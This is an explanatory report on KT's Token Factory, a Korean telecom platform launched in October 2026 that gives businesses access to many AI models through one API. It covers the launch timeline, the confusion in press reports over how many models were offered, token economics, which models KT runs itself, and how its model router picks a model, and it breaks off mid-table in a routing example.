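# KT Token Factory: a Korean telecom company's platform for using many AI models through one service

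## What did KT launch in October 2026?

KT Token Factory is a platform that lets businesses use AI models from many developers through one connection, with one bill and one set of controls. KT, one of South Korea's three big telecom companies, presented it to reporters on 27 October 2026 and set the launch for 30 October. KT is offering it to businesses first and plans to open it to individuals from March 2027.

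KT mainly sells mobile service, broadband and internet television, and its group also includes a cloud company and an online bank. The group's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was just under 7 trillion won, 1.8% less than a year before, according to 안 (2026) in *KT 3Q 영업익 5053억, 6.1% 감소⋯"일회성 기저효과 영향"(종합)*. KT's chief executive, Park Yoon-young, wants to turn it into an "AX platform company". AX is the Korean industry's abbreviation for "AI transformation", meaning the adoption of AI in a company's work. 김 (2026), in *KT '토큰 팩토리' 출시해 AI 모델 500개 한데 모은다*, sees Token Factory as the first concrete service to come out of that plan.

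Four executives took part in the press conference. Park Sang-won, who heads KT's AX division, argued that companies now ask how to get results from AI rather than how capable it is. Lee Jin-hyung, head of the AX business unit, gave the timetable and business plan. Won Man-ho, whose unit looks after the platform, demonstrated it on screen, and Kim Jun-seok of KT's Agentic AI Lab explained where the promised savings come from.

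Lee gave the most specific account of the problem. KT already builds AI agents for companies (programs that carry out a task in many steps, calling a model at each one). Once an agent is running, he said, the customer has to integrate each new model as it comes out and has trouble finding out which department uses which model (박 and 홍, *AI 토큰도 통신처럼 판다...KT, 생산·유통 사업 진출*, ZDNet Korea, 2026).

### Tokens, inference, APIs and open weights

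AI models process text in units called tokens, which are often only parts of words. Model developers charge by the token, usually quoting one price per million tokens of input and a higher price per million tokens of output. KT's own model, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, costs 20 US cents per million input tokens and 80 cents per million output tokens on OpenRouter, according to 서 (2026), in *업스테이지 이어 KT도 '오픈라우터' 입성…국산 AI 모델 글로벌 진출 확대*. OpenRouter, KT's partner in this venture, is a US company that sells access to hundreds of models.

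Lee told the reporters that he had an AI write a program to analyse past winning lottery numbers, which took about 36 million tokens and cost about 15 dollars, or roughly 42 cents per million tokens. A short question and its answer might use a few hundred tokens. An agent uses far more because at each step it typically resends the model its instructions, the relevant files and much of its earlier work, and those tokens are counted each time.

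Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A developer pays a large sum up front to train a model, but every request adds an inference cost. Inference requires specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and whoever owns them handles the customer's text.

An API (application programming interface) lets a company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Most business use of AI runs through APIs rather than a chat window. Each model developer usually has its own API, with a separate sign-up and invoice, but Token Factory gives customers access to all of them through a single API.

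Some of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run the models on their own machines. KT runs one of these, Google's Gemma 4 31B, on its own processors in Korea. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is not open-weight, so KT can only pass a customer's request to a company that runs it.

At launch KT listed 73 models. It ran seven of them itself and brokered the other 66, meaning that customers reach them through KT but other companies operate them. The same screens cover both kinds.

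### What the customer sees

홍 and 박 (2026) give the fullest description of those screens in *AI 모델마다 성능·가격 다른데...기업은 어떻게 골라 쓸까*. They watched Won's demonstration three days before launch, so they describe the product as KT chose to show it rather than as a customer would experience it.

A developer starts by filtering the catalogue. Each model's page lists its maker, its prices for input and output, and a separate, lower price for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed and can reuse. The page also gives latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). The importance of each figure depends on the job. An eight-second delay before each reply would make a customer-service bot annoying however cheap it is, but would not matter when summarising a thousand contracts overnight.

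The platform also has a trial screen next to the catalogue, where a developer picks several models, types one prompt, and gets the answers side by side, each with the number of tokens it used and the time it took. The token counts help a buyer compare the price per answer, which the price per token alone does not show. If one model charges $1 per million output tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, while another charges 60 cents and uses 1,000, the second is 40% cheaper per token but costs 20% more per answer. A single prompt is a very small sample, though, so a company with a serious workload would want to run a few hundred of its own past requests through the API before choosing a model.

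To use a model for real work, the developer needs an API key, a string of characters that identifies the sender of each request so that the platform can charge the right customer. The administrator invites developers, issues the keys, and sets daily and monthly limits on each one. A company that gives each team its own key can see how much each team spends.

A finance department will probably care most about the limits. If a faulty agent repeated a job like Lee's lottery program a hundred times overnight, it would run up about 1,500 dollars instead of 15. A daily limit on the agent's key would stop the loss early, but a buyer would want to know exactly how. If the platform refuses every request once the limit is reached, it would inconvenience people using an internal tool, but it would take down a service that the company's customers use.

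The administrator also has a dashboard that shows the number of requests, the share that succeeded, the tokens used and the total cost for any period, with usage broken down by model, key and user. This addresses Lee's complaint that companies can't tell who is using what. Another panel shows how many tokens KT's prompt compression has removed and what share of requests it affected. KT says its technology can cut token use by up to 25%, and a customer can compare that claim with its own figures on this panel, though KT does the counting.

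An administrator can also block particular models, allow only those that run in Korea, and restrict access to certain network addresses. They can turn on guardrails, which are filters that check requests and answers for things like resident registration numbers or words the company has banned.

김 (2026), in *통신 넘어 AI 사용량 과금으로…KT, ‘토큰팩토리’ 30일 출시*, stresses that a company no longer has to sign up and pay separately for each model. With one API, developers should be able to switch models by changing a name in the code, or leave the choice to KT's model router, the software that picks a model for each request. Switching is seldom quite that easy in practice, because instructions that work well with one model can work badly with another. But the contract, API key and invoice stay the same, and in a large company these can take longer to arrange than the code.

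### The timetable, and whether KT kept to it

Lee gave four dates at the press conference, according to the question-and-answer account by 안 (2026), in *[일문일답] "AI 토큰 사용이 부담된다면?"⋯25% 절약, KT '토큰팩토리' 뭐길래*.

| Date | What KT announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Launch for businesses, with 73 models | Launched on time |
| November 2026 | More than 500 models, through OpenRouter | No confirmation found |
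| December 2026 | Improved functions | Month still under way |
| March 2027 | Access for individual developers and the general public | Still to come |

The evidence for the first row is decent. 이데일리's *KT, AI 모델 7종 이용료 한 달간 30% 할인…토큰팩토리 출시 기념* (2026), published on the morning of 30 October, reports that KT was marking the launch by taking 30% off the price of its seven self-run models until 30 November. KT held its quarterly earnings call eleven days later, and 안 (2026), in *KT, B2B 수주 20% '껑충'⋯AIDC도 200MW 의사결정 '완료' [컨콜 종합]* refers to Token Factory as a service that KT launched the month before. Both reports rest on what KT told the press and investors, and neither quotes a customer, but the discount suggests that the service was already on sale.

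Most readers of the Korean press will have come away with the wrong number of models. 안 (2026), in *KT, AI 모델 500개 모은 '토큰팩토리' 공개⋯"비용 최대 25% 절감*, gives 500 in the headline and more than 500 in the text, and includes the launch date but not the figure of 73. The headline of 서울신문's *AI 500종 맘대로 쓰는 KT ‘토큰팩토리’* (2026) describes 500 kinds of AI that people can use as they please. 정 (2026), in *KT, AI 모델 통합·관리 플랫폼 '토큰팩토리' 출시*, also gives more than 500, and the headline dates the launch to 27 October, three days too early.

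The timing of these reports suggests how this came about. 정's report and 안's first report both went online at 10 a.m. on 27 October, probably based on material KT had sent out in advance. The figure of 73 appeared that afternoon, in articles by reporters who had heard Lee speak. So KT does not seem to have hidden the smaller number, which it gave when it laid out the schedule, but the larger one had been published several hours earlier.

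Even the larger number is a little unclear. In the question-and-answer report, Lee talks of expanding to a total of more than 500 models in November. 박 and 홍, like 김 in the report on the launch date, write that OpenRouter would add about 500 to the original 73, for a total of about 570. Either way, a business that signed up on 30 October got about an eighth or a seventh of the number in the headlines. It might not have missed the rest. KT's examples of the 500 range from GPT-6 Astra to Meta's Llama 4, a model from 2025, and a long catalogue always includes many models that few customers will use. A company that needs one strong model, one cheap one and one that runs in Korea could well have found all three among the 73.

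Searches of news from November and early December 2026 found no report that the other models arrived in November, and no report of a delay. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since newspapers cover a product's unveiling far more readily than the second stage of its rollout. 안's account of the 10 November earnings call gives no model count, but it says Park Sang-won talked about adding to KT's own GPUs so that KT can run more inference itself. The live catalogue on KT's site would show directly whether the models have been added.

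On 13 November, KT's Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro appeared on OpenRouter, as 서 reports, and OpenRouter's users can now call it without connecting to KT separately. KT is selling its own model through OpenRouter under the same partnership. OpenRouter vets suppliers for compatibility, server stability and response performance before admitting them, so the listing shows that the two companies have a working technical connection. It is separate from the expansion, because it does not give Token Factory customers access to any of OpenRouter's models.

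KT promised improved functions in December but didn't name them, so almost any update would count, and the promise will be hard to check even afterward. The March plan will be easier to check because KT has committed to a subscription for individuals, which people should be able to sign up for without a corporate contract.

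## Why is a telephone company selling AI by the token?

Token Factory grew out of a plan that Park Yoon-young presented in Seoul on 6 July 2026, at his first press conference since becoming KT's chief executive in March. Park pledged 18 trillion won, about 11.8 billion dollars, for networks, security and AI infrastructure, and named a "token factory" as one of KT's new businesses. *New KT CEO vows $12 bil. investment* (Nam, 2026) gives the following breakdown of the money.

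| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Information security and IT | 4 trillion won | Three years |
| Networks, including 6G and satellite links | 8 trillion won | Three years |
| Data centres | 5 trillion won | Five years |
| Undersea cables | 1 trillion won | Not stated |

So two thirds of the money is for strengthening the business KT already had. None of it is set aside for Token Factory by name, although the service needs data centres. *KT, 통신 역량 기반 'AX 플랫폼 컴퍼니' 도약* (정, 2026) reports that by September KT was presenting the last two rows as a package of about 6 trillion won for AI infrastructure, with the 5 trillion buying 1 gigawatt of extra data centre capacity. That capacity works out at about 3.3 million dollars per megawatt. The AI processors to fill a megawatt cost several times as much, so KT is presumably counting on tenants to bring most of their own. Park said the expansion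 is based on demand that customers have already committed to.

Park's goal was 1 trillion won a year in combined overseas revenue by 2030 from AX services, the token factory and stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary one). That would be 3 to 4% of KT's current group revenue. KT has not said how much of it should come from tokens. When reporters asked in October for Token Factory's 2028 sales target, Lee Jin-hyung said it was too early to disclose one, 안 reports.

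### From minutes to bytes to tokens

Park made the case for the business in a question-and-answer session after the July presentation, recorded by 안 (2026) in *KT "토큰 팩토리 등 AX 신성장 모델로 성장 실현"*. Subscribers to ChatGPT and similar services have paid a fixed monthly fee whether they ask an occasional question or generate images all day, though heavier use costs the provider more. Someone paying 20 dollars a month who had an AI write two programs like Lee's lottery program would use about 30 dollars' worth of tokens. Park expects providers to start charging for what each customer uses.

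With metered prices, companies would then want to know how many tokens each employee used and on what work. Park's solution is a "token gateway", a single point that all of a company's requests pass through, where software can count them and direct them to a suitable model.

Park argued that AI companies lack experience in billing, while a telecom company already charges millions of customers under plans and bundles that keep changing. In October, Lee described KT's unit of billing as moving from the minute for voice calls, to the byte for internet and mobile data, to the token in 2026 (박 and 홍). KT modelled its token detail record, the log used to bill each customer, on the call records used for phone bills. Park said that combining the gateway and billing with data centres gives KT a business that can make money.

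The first step is partly out of date and partly doubtful. Businesses that reach models through an API already pay by the token, so Token Factory's present customers had made the change before KT arrived. For individuals, KT plans to offer a subscription in March 2027. Telephone carriers similarly spent years moving customers from charges per minute and per megabyte to monthly plans, many of them unlimited. A carrier still has to measure use under a flat plan, if only to avoid losing money on it. Park's argument therefore works better as a claim about measurement than as a forecast of how customers will be billed.

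Tokens also differ from minutes and bytes in who supplies them, which matters more for KT's profits. KT carried the minutes and bytes it billed over its own network, which few companies had the licences or money to copy. With a brokered model, another company produces the tokens and KT passes them on. Tokens also aren't a standard unit, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another.

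### Which of these skills are scarce?

Many companies already count tokens and bill for them. Every large model developer does it for its own API, and cloud companies were charging for computing by use long before the current AI boom. OpenRouter, KT's partner, advertises a dashboard of requests, tokens and spending, and monthly budgets that trigger an alert at 80% and cut off use at 100%. It claims more than 10 million users. According to Contrary Research, two people founded the start-up in 2023. In about three years, and without a telephone network, it built a metering business far larger than anything KT has yet shown.

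Payments companies want this business too. Contrary Research also notes that Stripe, which processes online payments, reportedly agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than 7 billion dollars. Stripe already has the ability to handle billing, since its business is charging customers on other companies' behalf.

Korean journalists raised the same doubt early. NewsTomato's *(KT 박윤영호 100일 점검)②토큰 팩토리 내세웠지만…사업모델 검증대* (2026), published four days after Park's presentation, points out that global technology companies already run their own models, APIs and billing, and questions what role that leaves for KT. It also criticizes KT for lacking core AI assets such as its own large language model. That criticism now looks weaker, because KT's own Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro was among the models available at launch.

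KT has advantages that a start-up in San Francisco would struggle to match, mostly its buildings and existing contracts. Nam reports that KT owns more than 3,500 telephone exchange buildings across the country and wants to use them to put about 25 data centres near industrial sites, which would shorten the delay before a model responds. KT also has contracts with Korean companies for leased lines and cloud services, and their purchasing departments may find it easier to add a line to KT's monthly invoice than to approve a new foreign supplier. These advantages help KT sell to Korean businesses but would do little for Park's overseas revenue goal. SK Telecom and LG U+, the other two big carriers, have similar advantages.

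Park Sang-won, the head of KT's AX division, said in July that KT could generate tokens at the lowest cost by getting the most out of its processors. That would give KT an advantage wherever its customers are, but the company gave no cost figures to support the claim.

### How fast is demand growing?

To argue that the market is worth entering, Lee cited OpenRouter statistics in October that showed a 35-fold rise in tokens processed over a year. 박 and 홍 put the total for that year at about 172 trillion. 안, reporting on the same launch, says the 35-fold figure comes from OpenRouter's weekly statistics and describes it as growth in global AI token consumption.

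The 172 trillion is the total for one week. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives the same number for 5 to 11 October 2026, also from OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts October at 790 trillion tokens, or about 178 trillion a week. As a total for the year, 172 trillion would be far too small. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that the platform was already handling 7.18 trillion tokens a week in late November 2025, and even at that rate it would have passed 172 trillion in under six months. KT's slides probably gave a weekly figure, and the word "weekly" was dropped before publication.

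The growth rate looks sound. Dividing 172 trillion by 35 gives about 4.9 trillion tokens for a week in October 2025, which is consistent with the 7.18 trillion the platform reached the following month. Yicai Global's figure for the week to 22 November 2026 is 210 trillion, 29 times the level a year earlier.

But these figures cover only the traffic that OpenRouter routes, as its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) notes. Yicai Global lists what they leave out: developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study that the venture capital firm a16z published with OpenRouter data late that year. That is roughly 60 trillion a week, or twelve times OpenRouter's volume at the time. A small platform can grow 35-fold by drawing customers from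 other services, which the market as a whole can't do.

NewsTomato quotes a Goldman Sachs Research forecast that global use will grow from 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026 to 120 quadrillion in 2030. That is a 24-fold increase over four years, so use would slightly more than double each year. The market would still be growing very fast, and KT could have made its case with that forecast.

The OpenRouter data support one part of KT's explanation, that AI agents are driving the growth. EconoTimes reports that API keys OpenRouter classifies as belonging to agents accounted for 76% of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. If total volume rose 35-fold, agent traffic rose more than 300-fold and everything else about ninefold. KT's customers find this kind of use hard to track.

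### Tokens sold and money earned

Revenue has grown much more slowly than volume. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, because the average price per token fell by 83% (EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026)). In the latest four-week comparison, use rose 39% and spending did not rise. Some of the fall in price comes from customers moving to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. A token seller in this market has to increase its volume quite fast just to keep its revenue steady.

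A large company like KT has to sell a great many tokens before the income becomes noticeable. Lee's lottery program cost an average of about 0.42 dollars per million tokens, counting input and output together. At that price, KT would have to sell nearly 1,600 trillion tokens to take in one trillion won (about 650 million dollars), which is as many as OpenRouter handles in two months at its October pace. This is only a rough estimate. The price comes from a single job on a model that the press reports don't name, so it doesn't indicate what KT charges.

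OpenRouter's income is also small compared with KT's. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter was earning at a rate of $140 million a year in July 2026, after several months of very rapid growth. That is less than 1% of KT's revenue. OpenRouter keeps only a small cut of what its customers spend, which is one reason KT wants to run models itself.

*KT, 오픈라우터 공급 한 달만 토큰 5000억개 처리* (홍, 2026) reports that KT's seven self-run models processed 500 billion tokens in the first month after KT began supplying them to OpenRouter's users, and that KT handled up to 20% of the platform's traffic for Gemma 4 31B. That share of a popular open-weight model's traffic is a respectable start for a new supplier, but the sums involved are small. At the lottery program's average price, 500 billion tokens would be worth about 210,000 dollars, though KT's actual prices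 vary by model. OpenRouter as a whole processes that many tokens in about 24 minutes at November's pace. These sales are also to OpenRouter's customers around the world, so they don't show how many Korean companies have signed up for Token Factory.

### What Chinese telecom companies earn

The best evidence that a telephone company can earn substantial revenue from tokens comes from China. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom took in 9.8 billion yuan, or about 2 trillion won, from their token businesses in the first quarter of 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *中 통신사, 'AI 토큰'으로 분기 2兆 벌었다…한국도 사업화 시동*. Those businesses had 39.5 million individual subscribers and more than 106,000 business customers. The figures come from an internal analysis by LG U+, which was studying whether to enter the business. The 9.8 billion yuan is revenue, before subtracting the cost of models and computing.

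It is unclear how much of that revenue customers paid for tokens. The carriers sell tokens alone or in bundles. A token-only plan costs 7.5 yuan a month for 1 million tokens (about $1) or 22.5 yuan for 10 million (about $0.30 per million). One China Unicom bundle costs 359 yuan a month and includes mobile data, broadband, a cloud computer and 90,000 requests to models such as DeepSeek's. If LG U+ counted the full price of such bundles, much of the 9.8 billion yuan would be ordinary telephone and internet revenue, but 박's report doesn't say whether it did.

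If all 39.5 million individuals had the 22.5-yuan plan for the whole quarter, they would have paid about 2.7 billion yuan, leaving 7.1 billion for the businesses to pay, or some 67,000 yuan each. That is possible if many of the businesses are large, but a few million households on bundles could also account for most of the 7.1 billion. The Chinese figures show that carriers can attach tokens to tens of millions of subscriptions, but without the split between the two kinds of plan, they don't show what those tokens are worth.

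KT could copy the Chinese carriers' bundles more easily than it could match their subscriber numbers. South Korea has about 51 million people, and KT would have to sign up more than three quarters of them to have as many individual subscribers as the Chinese carriers. It won't open Token Factory to individuals until March.

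## Where do the models come from, and which does KT run itself?

KT runs only seven of Token Factory's 73 launch models itself, though customers use the same API and get a single bill for all of them. KT forwards requests for the 66 brokered models to at least one other company, which has to be paid and whose service must be working for the customer to get an answer.

### Following a request down each route

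When a company's software sends Token Factory a request, such as a contract to summarise, KT checks the API key and its spending limit, applies any guardrails and prompt compression the administrator has turned on, and sends the request to the model that the customer named or KT's router picked. KT hasn't published the exact order of these steps. A serious fault in this part of the platform could cut customers off from every model, wherever it runs.

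If the model is Google's Gemma 4 31B, the contract goes to GPUs in one of KT's data centres, where KT has loaded the parameters that Google published. Google never sees the contract. KT counts the tokens for the bill, runs its guardrails on the summary and sends it back. The customer pays KT, which pays for the processors and electricity. Google gives Gemma away, so KT probably owes it nothing for the request. Payment may work differently for the Korean models, since 박 and 홍 quote Lee Jin-hyung as saying that KT will make its money under contracts with the model suppliers. Those developers presumably get a share, but KT hasn't disclosed the terms.

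Only KT or the customer's own connection can cause an outage on this route, and there may be no backup when KT does. Other companies also host Gemma, and KT could send requests to one of them when its own GPUs fail, but it hasn't said it would. A customer that allows only models run in Korea wouldn't want KT to do this.

If the model is GPT-6 Astra, KT has to send the contract to another company. If KT uses OpenRouter, the contract goes to OpenRouter's servers and then to OpenAI or a cloud company that sells OpenAI's models, and the summary comes back the same way. The customer pays KT, and KT pays OpenRouter, which keeps a small cut and pays the company that ran the model. Any of the three companies can cause an outage.

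Each extra company adds some risk of an outage. If KT, OpenRouter and the model's operator were each available 99.9% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would be up about 99.7% of the time. That means roughly two hours and ten minutes of outages a month, instead of 43 minutes with one company. (The 99.9% is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the three.) KT offers larger customers a service-level agreement, a contract that guarantees a level of service, but it hasn't said whether the guarantee covers models that other companies run.

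### The seven self-run models

안's question-and-answer account of the launch gives the full list.

| Model | Developer | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT | South Korea |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | South Korea |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | South Korea |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | United States |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
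| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

KT can run the two Chinese models in Korean data centres because Moonshot and Z.ai published the parameters. Neither developer handles the customer's text, which matters to companies that won't send documents to a server in China. But running a model in Korea doesn't change its training, so if a developer trained its model to avoid subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, KT's copy will avoid them too unless KT retrains it.

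In September, Lee gave some idea of the Korean models' strengths when he described a free AI service that KT is building for the public. KT would use Solar, from the start-up Upstage, for most of the work, Motif's model for long texts and its own for tasks that combine text with images or other media, according to 서 (2026), in *KT "'모두의 AI'로 검색·쇼핑·공공 연결…국산 AI 5종 최적 활용*. That is a decent recommendation for Solar, since KT has a large language model of its own and a reason to favour it.

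The last row of the table may already be out of date. In December, 홍 named GLM 5.3 Flash, rather than GLM-5.3, among the seven models that KT supplies to OpenRouter. Developers normally use "Flash" for a smaller and cheaper version. KT may have replaced one with the other, or it may offer the full version to Token Factory's customers and the smaller one abroad. Someone may also have left off the word "Flash" in October. A business that chose GLM for its quality should check which version it is getting.

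KT plans to increase the number of self-run models to ten or a little more in 2027, 박 and 홍 report.

### Where did the other 66 come from?

KT hasn't explained how it supplied the 66 brokered models at launch. It planned to connect OpenRouter's catalogue only in November, so it must have had contracts with the developers, bought access from cloud companies that resell their models, or had an early, partial connection to OpenRouter. In his demonstration, Won Man-ho picked models from the GPT, Qwen and Mi:dm families to compare, as 홍 and 박 describe. GPT belongs to OpenAI, and Qwen to the Chinese company Alibaba. KT therefore seems to have had working access to OpenAI's models before the November link, but the demonstration doesn't show who provided it.

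Who runs each model matters to a buyer because two brokered models on the same screen could depend on different companies, with different reliability records and rules about keeping customers' text.

It is also unclear whether the 66 included Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. KT's short list of example brokered models had neither, only GPT-6 Astra, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4. That doesn't rule them out, though it would be a little strange to advertise Llama 4 and leave out Claude if both were available.

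OpenRouter carries both Claude and Gemini, so the November expansion could have brought them in, but that isn't guaranteed. OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models, while KT promised more than 500. KT may have been leaving some out or using an older count. A company that depends on Claude or Gemini should check that KT's catalogue includes it before signing a contract.

### The deal with OpenRouter

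OpenRouter is a marketplace that had 97 approved suppliers in mid-November, according to 서. Several suppliers compete to run the same popular open-weight model. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page on Kimi K3 describes three ways to choose among them: by speed, by price, or by a balance of the two. OpenRouter also monitors the suppliers continuously and moves a request to the next-best one when the first returns an error.

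For a brokered request, KT's router could therefore pick the model, and OpenRouter could then pick the company that runs it. If one host of Kimi K3 goes down, OpenRouter can use another, but this doesn't help if OpenRouter itself goes down. A closed model has fewer possible hosts, although OpenRouter lists three for Claude: Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

Lee said that KT takes the models from OpenRouter and adds its own routing, token-saving and security functions, rather than simply reselling OpenRouter's service. OpenRouter already sells similar functions, including automatic model choice and rules about which suppliers may see or keep a prompt. If KT takes only the models, its customers will depend on KT for equivalent functions.

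DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so other companies can run them, and a request for DeepSeek V4 could go to DeepSeek in China or to another company elsewhere. OpenRouter lets its direct customers exclude suppliers, but KT hasn't said whether its own customers can accept DeepSeek V4 from one supplier and refuse it from another.

KT also supplies models to OpenRouter. When a developer in Brazil calls Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro through OpenRouter, the request goes to KT's GPUs in Korea. KT is then the supplier, as OpenAI is when a Korean company calls GPT-6 Astra. 박 and 홍 compare this side of the business to Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run models on their own infrastructure. Lee described the relationship as buying and selling at the same time, and said KT would be the first telecom company to list Korean models on OpenRouter.

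The selling half may matter more to KT. Any Korean business can sign up with OpenRouter directly, so the catalogue doesn't set KT apart. Korean processors are harder to find on OpenRouter, which advertises processing that stays within the European Union or the United States but offers no equivalent for Korea.

### Korean models on OpenRouter

Upstage listed Solar Pro 4 on a global developer platform in August 2026, making it the first Korean model there, and reported 80 billion tokens of use in the first three days (이, 2026, *업스테이지 '솔라 프로 4', 韓 모델 최초 글로벌 개발자 플랫폼에*). Some of that traffic may have come through Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the American company Nous Research, which Upstage connected to the model right after the release.

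KT's Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro followed on 13 November. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses only 12 billion for each token. Such a model contains many small networks, called "experts", and a selector that activates a few of them for each token. Each token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in a 12-billion-parameter model, which makes the model cheaper to run. The processors still need enough memory for all 120 billion parameters, since the next token may use different experts.

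The model can handle about 260,000 tokens at once, or about two novels in English, counting the request and everything sent with it. A context this long is useful for agents and for companies with long contracts or technical manuals.

홍 reports that KT's seven models processed 500 billion tokens across 60 million requests in their first month on OpenRouter. That averages about 8,300 tokens per request, far more than a short question and answer would use, which suggests that much of the traffic came from agents or long documents.

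KT's total of 500 billion tokens works out at about 17 billion a day across the seven models, compared with nearly 27 billion a day for Solar Pro 4 alone in its first three days. The comparison is a bit unfair to KT, since developers rush to try a new model and many then leave. KT didn't break its total down by model, but Gemma could account for most of it, since up to a fifth of OpenRouter's Gemma traffic goes through KT. In that case, foreign developers would be using KT mainly as a host for Google's model. The total is decent evidence that KT can run models for customers abroad, but it is little help in judging demand for Korean ones.

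### Making the self-run models cheaper to run

When KT runs a model itself, it keeps whatever it saves on processors unless it passes the savings on to customers. Lee said at the launch that KT can shrink a model by up to seventy-odd percent while losing less than 5% of its performance. He didn't name the method, but quantization would fit.

A model's parameters are numbers, and developers often store each one in 16 bits. Quantization rounds them so that each takes up only 8 or 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software usually divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, which lets the spacing between the values vary from block to block. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model just under 75% smaller, because the scaling factors also take up space.

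For Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, that would mean about 60 gigabytes instead of 240. An Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre GPU, has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit on one B200 instead of two. It would probably also answer faster, because the GPU reads the active parameters from memory for each token it generates. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would shrink from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4 and still need at least eight B200s. The cost of running a model falls by less than its size, because the GPU also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

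The 5% is harder to interpret, because Lee didn't say what tests KT used. If a model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly lost 5% of its score, it would get 85.5 right, and its errors would rise from 10 to 14.5, a 45% increase. An average could also hide a bigger loss on one kind of work, such as very long documents.

KT hasn't said which of the seven models it has shrunk, if any. A customer who calls Kimi K3 through KT might get a slightly weaker version than the one Moonshot runs. Sending the same few hundred requests to both would show whether the difference matters.

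KT's other efficiency claim concerns "AI for All", the government programme behind its free public service. Lee said in September that if KT received 100 GPUs for the programme, it could do the work of about 121. He credited prompt compression, caching, and dividing the work between GPUs and Korean AI chips. KT has not published a measurement of the same gain in Token Factory. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the programme's operators, including KT's consortium, are to receive 512 B200s from the government this year.

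Caching saves work that a model would otherwise repeat. A model calculates intermediate results for every token it reads. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, as an agent's requests often do, the server can reuse the stored results and process only the new part. On OpenRouter, one supplier of Kimi K3 charges $3 per million input tokens, but $0.30 per million cached ones. If an agent sends 100,000 tokens and 90,000 of them are cached, the input costs about 6 cents instead of 30. Lee may have meant this or a simpler kind of caching, in which the server stores whole answers and returns them when someone repeats a question.

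Even if the figure of 121 is right, KT would need about 17% fewer GPUs for the same work, a useful but modest reduction. Some of that gain would go to customers, because KT bills for fewer tokens when it compresses a prompt. Some may also come from extra hardware, since a Korean chip that takes work away from a GPU has to be bought and powered. Telecompaper's *KT launches enterprise sovereign AI appliance using Korean NPU and LLM* reports that KT sells companies a server that runs an older Mi:dm model on a processor from the Korean firm Rebellions. But KT hasn't said whether Token Factory uses such chips, or how many GPUs the service has.

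The number of GPUs affects reliability as well as cost. Lee said in September that KT would keep about 20% spare capacity for AI for All, the free chatbot it plans to launch in December, and add GPUs of its own if demand exceeded that. If those weren't enough, he couldn't rule out slowing or limiting people's requests. If the GPUs KT holds in reserve also serve Token Factory, a rush of chatbot users could slow down the models that businesses pay for.

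## How does the platform choose a model for each request?

KT's Auto Model Router picks a model when the customer hasn't named one. It is designed to send easy work to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard work. 박 (2026) explains in *KT AI 모델 라우팅 기술, 글로벌 벤치마크 2위* that a plain translation might go to a small model and a complicated analysis to a top one. KT attributes only about 5 percentage points of its advertised 25% saving to routing, but the choice of model also matters to customers because a poor one can spoil the answer.

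### The steps KT describes

In his October demonstration, Won Man-ho explained that KT tests the models in advance and records quality scores for each, 홍 and 박 report. When a request comes in, the router predicts how good the answer needs to be, without running the models. It then drops every model that falls short and picks the remaining one that best fits the customer's weights for quality and cost. The router considers only models the customer has allowed, 김 notes.

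The hard part is predicting from the request alone which model will answer it best. Sending every request to all 73 launch models and keeping the best answer would avoid the prediction, but someone would have to pay for 73 answers to use one. According to 박, the router uses the type of task, its difficulty and the field of knowledge, but KT hasn't published how the router turns these into a prediction.

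*Weave Router* (2026) describes how one public router chooses a model. A small embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The router finds the nearest cluster centre among those its maker, Weave, calculated beforehand, and takes a model from that cluster's ranking. Weave says this takes less than 50 milliseconds, which few people would notice in an answer that takes several seconds.

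A router like this picks a model that did well on similar requests, without checking whether it can handle the current one. Past performance is a reasonable guide for translating an email and a less reliable one for a request that looks routine but contains a hidden difficulty.

### A worked example

KT hasn't published the formula that combines quality and cost. A standard way to do it, given here only as an illustration, is to take the allowed models whose predicted quality is above the floor and calculate for each:

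score = w × q − (1 − w) × c / 10

Here q is the model's predicted quality on a scale from 0 to 1, c is its cost in dollars per thousand requests, and w is the weight the customer puts on quality, also from 0 to 1. Dividing the cost by 10 puts it on roughly the same scale as quality. The router picks the model with the highest score. With three invented models and no floor, the scores come out like this:

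| Model | Quality (q) | Cost (c) | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.78 | $0.50 | 0.365 | 0.697 | 0.755 |
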